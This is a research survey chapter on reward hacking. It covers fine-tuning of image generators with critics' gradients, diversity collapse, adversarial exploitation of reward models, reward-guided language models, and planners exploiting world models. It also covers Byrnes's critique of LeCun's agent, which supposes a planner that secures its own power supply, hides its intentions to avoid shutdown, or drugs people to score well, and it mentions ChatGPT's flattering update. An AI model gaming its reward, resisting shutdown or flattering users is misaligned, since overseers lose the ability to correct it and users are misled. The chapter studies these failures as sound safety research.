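The other critics also use the prompt. ImageReward learned from human ratings of pictures shown with their prompts, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*. For HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, annotators chose between two pictures made by various generators for the same prompt. PickScore also learned from choices between pairs, made by web app users who wrote their own prompts. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the same large open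 version of CLIP.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most critics trained on large sets of picture preferences predict people's choices in new comparisons with at most 65–70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's summary critics have similar accuracy. Some of the errors must come from real disagreement about taste.

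### Passing the gradient back through the sampler

DRaFT begins by generating a picture and scoring it. The computer then works backwards from the score, first to the picture and then through the denoising steps to the weights. Each step uses the same weights, so their total effect on the score is a sum over the steps:

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}.$$

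The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on step $t$, and the middle factor is the effect of step $t$ on the finished picture through the remaining steps. An update moves the weights a little in the direction that raises the score.

Storing every intermediate result for 50 steps would take too much memory, so Clark and colleagues stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest as needed. They also left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix $W$ now multiplies it by $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W$ has a million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with an inner dimension of 8 together have 16,000.

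Training with the full gradient worked, but DRaFT-K, which keeps only the terms for the last $K$ denoising steps, worked better. The table gives the average HPSv2 score on the HPSv2 benchmark after 10,000 training updates.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| Gradient through all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| Last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.350 |
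| Last step only | 0.347 |
| Last step, with extra noise samples | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

The likely reason is that the gradients grow very large over long chains. The middle factor in the sum is a product with one term for every remaining step. If each step enlarged a small change by 10%, 49 steps would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. Clark and colleagues measured larger gradients as $K$ increased, and limiting their size helped the full version but did not close the gap.

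A gradient through the last step alone can change the composition of a picture because the added weights operate at every step of generation. When the team switched these weights on for only the last few steps, the pictures changed little. The weights had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps to produce substantial changes.

The "extra noise samples" row shows DRaFT-LV, a low-variance variant. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture, removes it by repeating the last denoising step, and scores the result. Doing this twice for each picture and summing the gradients made training about twice as efficient, with roughly 10% more computation.

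ReFL, an earlier method, avoids the long chain by stopping at a random step near the end, jumping straight to the guess $\hat x_0$, and scoring that guess instead of a finished picture. The gradient passes only through the jump. If ReFL always stops at the last step, it is the same as DRaFT-1, the version of DRaFT with $K = 1$. DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL.

Clark and colleagues trained models to raise the aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. DDPO, a policy-gradient reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored pictures. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and the critic's gradient shows whether raising or lowering each one would increase the score.

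### Better pictures, then the same picture

Moderate training on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score improved one model. Its pictures were more detailed, and it almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time. But the trained model also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

With longer training on the aesthetic score, the pictures became nearly identical. Jena and colleagues found a similar loss of variety with PickScore. Their model still generated an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn when prompted, but with almost the same pose and background every time.

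Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the damage separately in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal prompts, and used each method's last checkpoint before it clearly over-optimised. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between pictures.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
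|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Scores from ImageReward, which was not used in training, fell sharply on average, although they varied a lot among the three training runs. Models trained with DDPO lost about as much diversity as those trained with DRaFT, so the collapse does not require gradient access, which mainly makes it happen sooner.

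Clark and colleagues' benchmark results also suggest that much of the gain was specific to the critic. The untrained generators they list had HPSv2 scores between 0.236 and 0.279. DRaFT-LV raised an old and fairly weak generator to 0.354, far above all of them, so the critic was probably scoring pictures unlike most of those it had learned from. Training on PickScore instead raised the HPSv2 score by less than a quarter as much as training directly on HPSv2 with DRaFT-1. Changing the training prompts kept more than four fifths of the gain. The comparison between critics is imperfect, because two good critics can reward different styles, but real improvements in quality should have carried over more fully.

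The effect on prompt-following is also uncertain. In contrast to the raccoon example, Jena and colleagues found in a wider measurement that DRaFT models trained on PickScore or HPSv2 consistently matched their prompts less well than the original models, as measured by CLIP.

### The dispute over the cause of the collapse

Clark and colleagues treat the collapse as reward hacking, which in their words "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". On this view, a fast optimiser is useful for testing critics because it exposes their faults early enough to correct them. One of the team's small training runs took about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips.

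Jena and colleagues reject this diagnosis. They argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, however good the critic is. The expected reward is the average score of all possible pictures, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each one. Any chance of producing a lower-scoring picture brings this average below the highest score, so the best policy for a prompt always produces the picture with the highest score.

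Suppose three pictures of a dog deserve scores of 8.0, 7.9 and 7.9, and the critic gives them those scores. A model that produces all three equally often averages 7.93, while one that produces only the first averages 8.0. Training therefore pushes the model towards producing only the first, although most users would accept a score a tenth of a point lower to get three different dogs.

The argument is correct, but it depends on three conditions. One is that a single picture has the highest score. The paper's appendix allows for ties, in which case any mixture of the tied pictures is equally good. A critic that gave every excellent picture the same top score would allow collapse but not force it.

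Another condition is that nothing else restrains the policy. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the three dogs would have probabilities of 38%, 31% and 31%. At $\beta = 0.01$, the first dog would have almost all of the probability.

The proof also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the best one. Real runs stop far short of this, and how much variety they lose depends on the optimiser. Lee and colleagues' own method, DAV, searches for several high-scoring pictures during generation and then trains the model to imitate all of them. Imitation training penalises the model for leaving out any of these pictures, whereas the usual reward maximisation does not. DAV reached an aesthetic score of 8.04, well above DRaFT's 7.22, with more diversity (0.53 against 0.46) and an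 ImageReward score of 0.95. A model can therefore reach 7.22 without losing as much variety as DRaFT did, although DAV's search adds considerably to the computation needed for training.

A toy experiment supports Jena and colleagues' main point. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny diffusion model on points in several clusters, using a known reward that was high in more than one cluster, so there was no learned critic to make mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning still made the model collapse when the KL penalty was weak, and failed to raise the reward when it was strong.

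Two fixes that Clark and colleagues tried without success also fit the theorem. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic critic during training, hoping that a changing critic would stop the generator from settling on one picture. The generator collapsed even when they switched off 95% of them. Jena and colleagues explain that the average over all these altered critics is another fixed reward, with its own highest-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues also tried adding a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch. This increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylised.

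But the theorem explains only the loss of variety. If the critic were perfect, the one remaining picture would be the best possible picture for its prompt. It would not have a lower ImageReward score than the untrained model's pictures, or fail to be a simple drawing when the prompt requested one. Those faults, and much of the similarity between pictures for different prompts, must come from the critic. The theorem allows a separate best picture for each prompt, but the aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so the same picture scores highest whether the prompt is for a dog or an octopus.

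Much of the disagreement is about what a perfect critic would be. If it is one that scores each picture exactly as people would score it alone, Jena and colleagues are right, and better labels cannot prevent collapse. But people who ask for several pictures usually want them to differ, and a score for a single picture cannot measure that. If a perfect critic must also account for this variety, the reward is deficient, as Clark and colleagues hold, though scoring single pictures more accurately would not fix it.

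### Why gradients lead to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that greatly changes a network's output. Anyone with the network's gradient can find one easily. Suppose that raising any one of an image's 786,432 colour values from its minimum to its maximum would raise or lower a critic's score by only 0.001. Moving every value by 1/255 of its range, in whichever direction helps, would then raise the score by about 3 points. Random moves of the same size would typically change it by only about 0.0035, because most of their effects cancel out. The gradient shows which direction helps for each value, while reinforcement learning has to find this out by trial and error.

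DRaFT has less freedom than this because it changes the generator's weights, not the pixels of one picture, and the same weights have to produce the pattern in many pictures. Clark and colleagues still succeeded in using it to train Stable Diffusion to fool an image classifier. For prompts such as "mouse", they rewarded pictures that the classifier labelled "cat". The trained model kept the mouse's shape but gave it a cat-like texture, because the classifier relied heavily on texture.

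Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose that reward hacking happens mainly where the critic's score changes steeply. They define the critic's sharpness as the average drop in score under the worst small change to a picture:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they take one step of length $\rho$ directly against the gradient and measure how far the score drops. For small $\rho$, the drop is roughly $\rho$ times the length of the gradient.

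They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked this measure throughout. When sharpness was higher, the other critics gave lower scores, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because the measurements came from training one model, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated, even if neither causes the other.

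Their repair is a more direct test. The generator maximises the lowest score the critic gives to a picture or any very slightly altered version of it, rather than the score of the picture alone. Suppose two changes would each raise a picture's score to 9, but a further tiny shift in the pixels could lower it to 6 after the first change and only to 8.8 after the second. Ordinary training treats the two changes as equally good, while the repaired method values them at 6 and 8.8. In practice, each update first moves the picture slightly in the direction that lowers the score and computes the gradient there. It does the same with the generator's weights. The critic needs no retraining.

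Kim and Sim added the repair to four methods. They used the low-variance version of DRaFT. AlignProp passes the gradient through a random number of final steps, and DRTune passes it through a tenth of the steps, spread over the whole chain. They trained the generators on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2 whose scores the table shows on a scale 100 times larger. They also scored the results with PickScore, which was not used in training.

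| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with repair | PickScore | PickScore with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Without the repair, AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score rose while its PickScore fell below that of the untrained model, which is the typical sign of reward hacking. With the repair, both rose. But the repair also raised the HPSv2.1 score for every method, which one would not expect if it only stopped the generator from exploiting that critic. Kim and Sim used each method's standard settings without tuning them, so some of the improvement may come from better optimisation, especially for AlignProp, whose score on its training critic had barely risen without the repair.

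The evaluation also relied on other models. PickScore and HPSv2 were built from the same version of CLIP and may share its weaknesses, just as a proxy and a gold model can share weaknesses. ImageReward scores improved too, but some of them differ between two of the paper's tables, such as the score for DRTune with the repair, which is 1.452 in one and 0.903 in the other. Kim and Sim did ask 17 people to compare pictures, but they describe this study as too small for firm conclusions.

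### Restraining the generator

The simplest restraint is to scale down the added weights after training. Because they are separate from the original weights, a developer can multiply them by a number between 0 and 1, which gives a model somewhere between the original and the trained one. Clark and colleagues compared this with early stopping and a KL penalty, training on HPSv2 and judging with PickScore. Scaling the weights worked best, and they used a factor of 0.75 for their main samples. A developer can also try another factor without retraining, whereas each new penalty strength needs another training run.

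Jena and colleagues found that the better method depended on the reward model. At a given reward, scaling tended to preserve more diversity in models trained on PickScore, while the KL penalty tended to preserve more in those trained on HPSv2. The right strength also varied greatly. A penalty weight of 10 gave good pictures with SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, but made training fail with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1.

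They argue that both restraints apply equally to all the denoising steps, although the early steps settle the overall composition and the later ones add detail. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, blends the noise predictions of the original and trained models during generation. It starts with the original model alone and gradually shifts to the trained one, so the original model supplies varied compositions and the trained one supplies the preferred style. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred its pictures to DRaFT's for both diversity and quality. The method did little to improve how well pictures matched their prompts, since a layout that is wrong after the early steps is hard to correct later.

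A KL penalty during training may do less to prevent reward hacking than its wide use suggests. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators using PPO with and without a penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, pictures from both kinds of run showed similar faults, so it had mostly delayed the hacking. Similarly, a penalty was found to act like early stopping in language models. The evidence for image generators is a visual comparison, not a measured curve of image quality.

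Combining several rewards helped more. When Liang and colleagues trained only on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement, the generator drew the objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding a human-preference score brought back richer scenes, because a bare background now lowered the total reward. The hacking became milder and started later, but it could still dominate a long run, which is consistent with the theorem because a weighted sum of rewards is still a single reward with a highest-scoring picture. The team recommends stopping early.

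Training on several rewards together can also lower the score on one of them. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liang and colleagues' method scored 0.976 on GenEval when it trained on GenEval alone, and 0.924 when it trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together for the same number of iterations.

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, uses additional critics without training on them. The idea is that only pictures with suspect rewards need a penalty. For each picture, GARDO calculates the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats according to two other critics, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on average on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.6. The KL penalty applies only to the most suspect pictures, about 10% of the total.

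GARDO also resets the reference policy, as Ackermann and colleagues did for language models, whenever the current policy has moved too far from it or after a fixed number of updates. It gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the others for the same prompt, but bad pictures get no credit for being unusual.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. The training did not use HPSv3, a newer human-preference critic.

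| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run's GenEval score with much less damage to quality and variety. It therefore did more than delay hacking, since a delay alone would have led to as much damage at the same reward. The model trained with GARDO still had a lower HPSv3 score than the untrained model, so the method did not remove the problem entirely. Part of the gain in diversity follows from the method's design, because GARDO rewards distance between pictures and the diversity measure averages such distances.

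He and colleagues also trained a model on a mixed reward, with 80% of the weight on legible text and 10% on each of the two critics that GARDO uses for its suspicion score. That model learned to write legible text more slowly than the one trained with GARDO. All these runs used policy gradients, and their main rewards were automatic checks for objects and text. The experiments therefore don't show how well a selective penalty would work against an optimiser that can follow a learned critic's gradient.

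## Using a critic's gradient at run time: steering text and planning actions

DRaFT uses a critic's gradient to change a generator's weights, but the gradient can also change a single output while the weights stay fixed. Dhariwal and Nichol did this for images in 2021 with classifier guidance. At each denoising step, the method computes a classifier's gradient on the noisy image and uses it to shift the image so that a chosen label, such as "dog", becomes more likely.

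Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a 2019 method, steers GPT-2 in a similar way. Before each new token, it shifts GPT-2's internal activations in the direction that raises a small classifier's score for an attribute such as positive tone. It then samples the token using the shifted activations.

Run-time guidance needs no retraining, so a developer can change the critic from one request to the next. But it repeats the optimisation for every output, and it can exploit the critic's errors more freely than DRaFT can.

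### Why words block the gradient

PPLM's classifier takes the language model's own activations as input, and these are continuous numbers. A reward model is usually a separate network that takes finished text as input and first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The gradient may show that moving an embedding slightly in some direction would raise the reward, but usually no token has the resulting embedding. The language model also picks each token at random from its probabilities, and a random pick has no derivative.

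Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, work on this problem in diffusion language models. These models start with an answer that is all blanks and fill in a few at a time, in any order. For every blank, the model gives each token $k$ in its vocabulary a probability $q_k$. Before the model fills the blank, guidance adjusts these probabilities to raise the reward.

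One earlier approach gives the reward model a soft word, the average of all the embeddings weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k q_k E_k.$$

Suppose a blank has a 60% chance of being "safe" and a 40% chance of being "risky", and the embeddings of these words are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The soft word is their weighted average, (0.6, 0.4). It changes smoothly with the probabilities, so its gradient is exact. But no real word has this embedding, and the reward model has never trained on anything like it.

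The other approach samples a real word, such as "safe", and gives the reward model (1, 0) as input, so the score is for valid text. To get a gradient, it measures the slope at "safe" and uses it to adjust both probabilities, as if the input had been the soft word. The further the sampled word is from the soft word, the less accurate this gradient is.

Tejaswi and colleagues' method, EntRGi, blends the two:

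$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}.$$

Here $e_{\text{hard}}$ is the sampled word's embedding, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$ is the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. The weight $w$ is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when every token is equally likely. If 3,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 8.0 and, with $\log K$ at about 11, the input would be 73% real word. When one token has nearly all the probability, the input is almost all soft word, which is then close to a real word.

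The method works less well when the model gives two words similar probabilities. In the example, the entropy is only 0.67, so $w$ is 0.06 and the reward model receives roughly (0.62, 0.38), which is still far from both words. Tejaswi and colleagues argue that the blend is always better than using real words alone, but they assume that the soft part does not make the reward model unreliable.

### What guidance gained

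The main tests used Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, and a reward model with 1.7 billion. Guidance made three gradient updates before each token, or up to 384 for a 128-token answer. Each method generated four answers per prompt, and the reward model picked the best. LMUnit, a separate judge with 72 billion parameters, also rated answers from 1 to 5. The table shows averages over three sets of prompts at the higher of two sampling temperatures, where answers vary more.

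| Method | Reward of best answer | LMUnit score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no guidance | 3.25 | 4.03 |
| Soft words | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| Real words | 3.53 | 4.05 |
| EntRGi | 4.02 | 4.09 |

EntRGi had the highest average reward, but the judge's scores differed little between methods. Guidance also used far more computation than best-of-4. Its benefit was larger at the lower temperature, where the judge's score on one set of prompts was 4.22 with EntRGi and 3.74 with best-of-4. The four unguided answers were probably too similar for the choice among them to matter.

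In Tejaswi and colleagues' detailed results with the two smaller reward models, going from four gradient updates per step to five lowered the judge's score by at most 0.09 on any set of prompts, and raised it on some. These changes are too small to support their statement that quality "collapses" with more than four updates. Five updates are also too few to show what strong optimisation would do.

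The team also fine-tuned diffusion models on the models' own guided answers. For the same number of training steps, this gave rewards up to 0.90 higher than a policy-gradient method, but it was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings. The same reward model supplied both the gradient and the final score, so some of the gain could be reward hacking.

### LeCun's agent and its two kinds of cost

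Actions can be continuous, which makes them easier to optimise with gradients than words are. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that chooses its actions by minimising a cost. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from the agent's sensors. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states they would lead to. A cost module assigns a cost to each predicted state, and the actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

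The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are intrinsic costs, which the designers fix in advance. For a robot they might include overloaded joints, dangerous heat or a low battery, and perhaps the pain of people nearby. LeCun wants these functions to be unchangeable, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The $\mathrm{TC}_j$ form a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$.

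To train the critic, the agent stores past states and their intrinsic costs in memory. The critic takes an old state and predicts an intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and training reduces the squared error. For example, a battery at 20% may have no intrinsic cost now, but the critic can learn to predict a later cost when the agent is far from a socket, because the battery usually runs out.

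This critic is a value function that learns from the intrinsic cost, not from human ratings. The designers would need ratings only for an intrinsic cost they can't write themselves. For example, sensors can't measure harmlessness as they can battery charge, so that cost would probably need a model trained on people's judgements, like the cost model in Safe RLHF.

### One planning cycle

A cycle begins when perception produces the current state $s[0]$. The actor proposes actions $a[0], a[1], \ldots$, the world model predicts the states $s[1], s[2], \ldots$, and the cost module adds up their costs. The gradient then passes from the cost back through the world model to the actions. For a cost on the second state, the effect of the first action is

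$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a[0]} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial s[2]}\,\frac{\partial s[2]}{\partial s[1]}\,\frac{\partial s[1]}{\partial a[0]}.$$

The agent needs a differentiable world model because it cannot get these derivatives from the real world. The actor changes the actions to lower the cost and repeats the prediction until the plan converges. It then carries out only the first action or the first few, stores the results for training the critic, and plans again from the new state.

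Suppose a robot has to push a cup to a mark 60 cm away in two pushes of lengths $a[0]$ and $a[1]$. In units of 10 cm, the world model predicts that the cup will end at $s = a[0] + a[1]$, and the intrinsic cost is $(s-6)^2$. Both pushes start at 0, where the slope of the cost with respect to each push is −12. With a step size of 0.25, the first update lengthens each push by 3 units, so the cup's predicted position is on the mark.

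A critic then adds a prediction of later costs, such as a spill when someone's elbow knocks the cup. In the critic's training data, the cup always stayed within the first 40 cm, where each 10 cm further from the elbow lowered later costs by 5. The elbow can't reach beyond 40 cm, so the predicted cost should level off there, but the critic predicts that it keeps falling.

At the mark, the intrinsic cost has a slope of 0 and the critic has a slope of −5, so the next update lengthens each push by 1.25 units. The cup's planned final position is now 8.5, which is 25 cm too far. The two slopes cancel there, so planning stops. Planning has lowered the predicted total cost by 6.25 but raised the true cost by the same amount.

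Planning again after each push helps with errors in the world model, because the robot sees where the cup really went. It doesn't help with this error in the critic, since every new plan would still aim for 8.5.

### Plans that succeed only in the model

Several experiments have tested what happens when planners optimise against learned world models. The planners mainly minimise the distance between the predicted state and a goal image, both represented by a neural network's features. These tests use no human ratings, and the errors are mostly in the world model, but the optimiser exploits them as it would exploit errors in a learned critic.

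*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient planning with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which uses no gradients, in a simulated maze. As gradient planning continued, the predicted distance to the goal fell, but when the simulator carried out the plans, the true distance did not. CEM samples many random plans, keeps those with the lowest predicted distance, samples new plans around them and repeats. It showed almost no gap between predicted and true distance.

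The team tried two ways of retraining the world model. In the first, they ran the planner's own plans in the simulator and added the true outcomes to the training data. In the second, they trained the model on adversarial examples, which they made by slightly changing recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the prediction error. The model still had to predict the recorded outcome. The table gives success rates when the agent replans as it acts.

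| Task | Gradient planner | Trained on its own plans | Trained on adversarial examples | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Door in a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Reaching with an arm | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training let the gradient planner match or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Fresh data from the planner's own attempts helped only in the maze, and even there it did not reduce the gap between predicted and true distance. In the Pong experiment, by contrast, fresh labels fixed the problem. Agrawal and colleagues think that the world model's uneven response to small changes in the actions matters more than missing data. Adversarial training smooths that response, much as Kim and Sim's fix for image generators aims to do. Too much adversarial training makes planning worse, presumably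 because the model must still distinguish between actions that really differ.

A related planner can exploit the world model through the states as well as the actions. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) lets the optimiser adjust a plan's intermediate states directly, so the computer can work on all the steps at once. A penalty pushes each state to match the world model's prediction from the step before. But the optimiser could change a state far from the goal by a tiny, physically meaningless amount that made the world model predict the agent would reach the goal in one step without acting.

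Their planner, GRASP, blocks the gradient that passes through the world model's state input and keeps the gradient for the actions. The loss is

$$\sum_t \|F(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\|^2 + \gamma \sum_t \|F(\bar s_t, a_t) - g\|^2,$$

where $F$ is the world model, $g$ is the goal, $\gamma$ is a weight, and the bar marks a state that the calculation treats as fixed. The first sum keeps the plan consistent, and the second pulls every step towards the goal. The planner also adds noise to the states so that it can find routes around obstacles.

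Psenka and colleagues prove that a differentiable loss that ignores the state gradient cannot guarantee that its best solutions obey the world model. GRASP blocks this gradient, so it regularly takes a few small steps of ordinary gradient planning. It raised success by up to 10% and took less than half the computing time.

CEM's apparent robustness has limits too. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) carried out CEM's current plan after every iteration on 148 problems in which an agent must pass through a door in a wall. The success rate reached 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In all 61 cases where the team could compare a failed final plan with an earlier plan that had worked, the world model predicted a lower cost for the failed plan.

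So an optimiser can exploit a model without using a gradient if it searches enough. The harm depends on the task and the model. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and gradient-free planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In a maze task with the same family of world model that Agrawal and colleagues used, CEM's final plan solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved, which agrees with the earlier result.

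The team traced the failures at the wall to a fault in the published training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The world model therefore underestimated movement by half, and the planner chose actions that were too large. When the team retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%. The fault was easy to miss because the model's error on held-out data was normal. The benchmark's usual procedure, which stops each search after 10 iterations and then replans, also hid the fault because it gave 88% success.

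Tian and colleagues also found a fix that leaves the world model unchanged. A small network infers which actions would connect the predicted states, and the planner penalises a plan if its actions differ from the inferred ones. The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and only the sum of the five can be inferred from the states, so the penalty compares sums. It raised CEM's success at the wall from 39% to 76%, but on one block-pushing task where CEM had lost few solutions, success fell from 67% to 52%.

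### Guardrails and the cost function that nobody has written

In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun still called for systems that plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". In talks, he calls the fixed safety terms in such an objective "guardrails". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives an early example, listing violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs.

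LeCun argues that the guardrails affect every decision because the agent does nothing except minimise its cost. In his view, a user can't get around them with a clever prompt, because they are not learned habits. He also argues that an objective is easier to design than a complete behaviour and works better in unexpected situations, since the agent can find a new way to satisfy it. He expects safety to improve through engineering, as it did in aviation.

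Two features of the 2022 design weaken this case. First, the costs form a weighted sum, so the task can outweigh a guardrail, just as helpfulness can outweigh safety in a weighted reward. Second, the configurator sets the weights, so even an intrinsic cost that nobody can change gives little protection if the configurator sets its weight close to zero.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more basic objection in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent kind or controllable. Some of the intrinsic costs LeCun gives as examples could do the opposite. If a low battery raises the cost, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, then a plan to secure its own power supply has a lower cost. Removing hunger,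 pain and curiosity from the intrinsic cost would not be enough, because control over resources helps with almost any goal, including useful ones such as designing a better solar cell.

LeCun suggests adding social terms, such as a low cost for seeing people happy, but does not explain how to compute them. Byrnes therefore imagines the obvious method, in which workers watch video from the robot and answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 10, such as whether people nearby are feeling joy or pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of their answers, and the designers freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. The network would then be a critic learned from human ratings.

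An agent could get a nearly perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, so that they praise it constantly. It might also make videos with strange textures that the frozen network misclassifies as happy people. The trainable critic can also be wrong, because it must estimate the future cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. The planner searches for plans with an unusually low estimated cost, and many of these will be plans that the frozen network or the critic has scored incorrectly.

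The planning experiments support the last part of this argument. Even weak planners found errors in models that had passed their usual tests, and longer searches could make the plans worse. The experiments do not show that a capable agent would deceive people or seize power, which requires much more foresight than a task such as pushing a block.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's description of a situation, not raw video. This is a fair reading of the paper, and Byrnes agreed that it might make texture tricks less of a problem. But people would have to label internal descriptions that they can't easily interpret. The descriptions also change as the world model learns, so a fixed cost function could receive numbers whose meaning has changed.

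Another commenter replied that the world model could learn very slowly too, perhaps changing little over five years, so that people and safety modules could keep up with it. This would reduce the mismatch but give up much of the learning ability the design is meant to provide. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests other changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes.

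A third proposal was to train a network to predict video of people, then train a simple classifier on its internal features to recognise how the people feel. Byrnes replied that this is ordinary good practice and that he had already assumed it. This training would probably make the critic more accurate on familiar scenes, but the planner could still search for unfamiliar ones.

Byrnes sees some promise in penalising plans that go too far from familiar situations, which is also the purpose of the KL penalty in language models. But he worries that the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. In the cup example, a rule that kept the cup within the 40 cm covered by the critic's training would have avoided the critic's error, but the cup would never have reached the mark.

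LeCun's comparison with aviation suggests fixing faults as they appear. Byrnes replies in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) that this works while an agent is too limited to interfere. A more capable planner might foresee that people would switch it off and hide its intentions from them. He thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains also plan and people are often kind, but he wants researchers to find it before making such agents more powerful.

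The disagreement matters less for hazards that a sensor can measure. Designers can already write a penalty for excessive force or heat, and a robot can check it against its sensors after every movement. For kindness or harmlessness they would need a trained model, and Byrnes argues that strong optimisation would push any such model into "pathological craziness". He compares the planner to a clever person who spends years learning to get high scores from a language-model judge, and he expects that person would become an expert at jailbreaking it.

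## Two faults in ChatGPT's reward signals

Optimisation against a flawed score has also affected ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases: an April 2025 update that flattered users, and a series of later models that kept mentioning goblins.

### A signal from thumbs up and thumbs down

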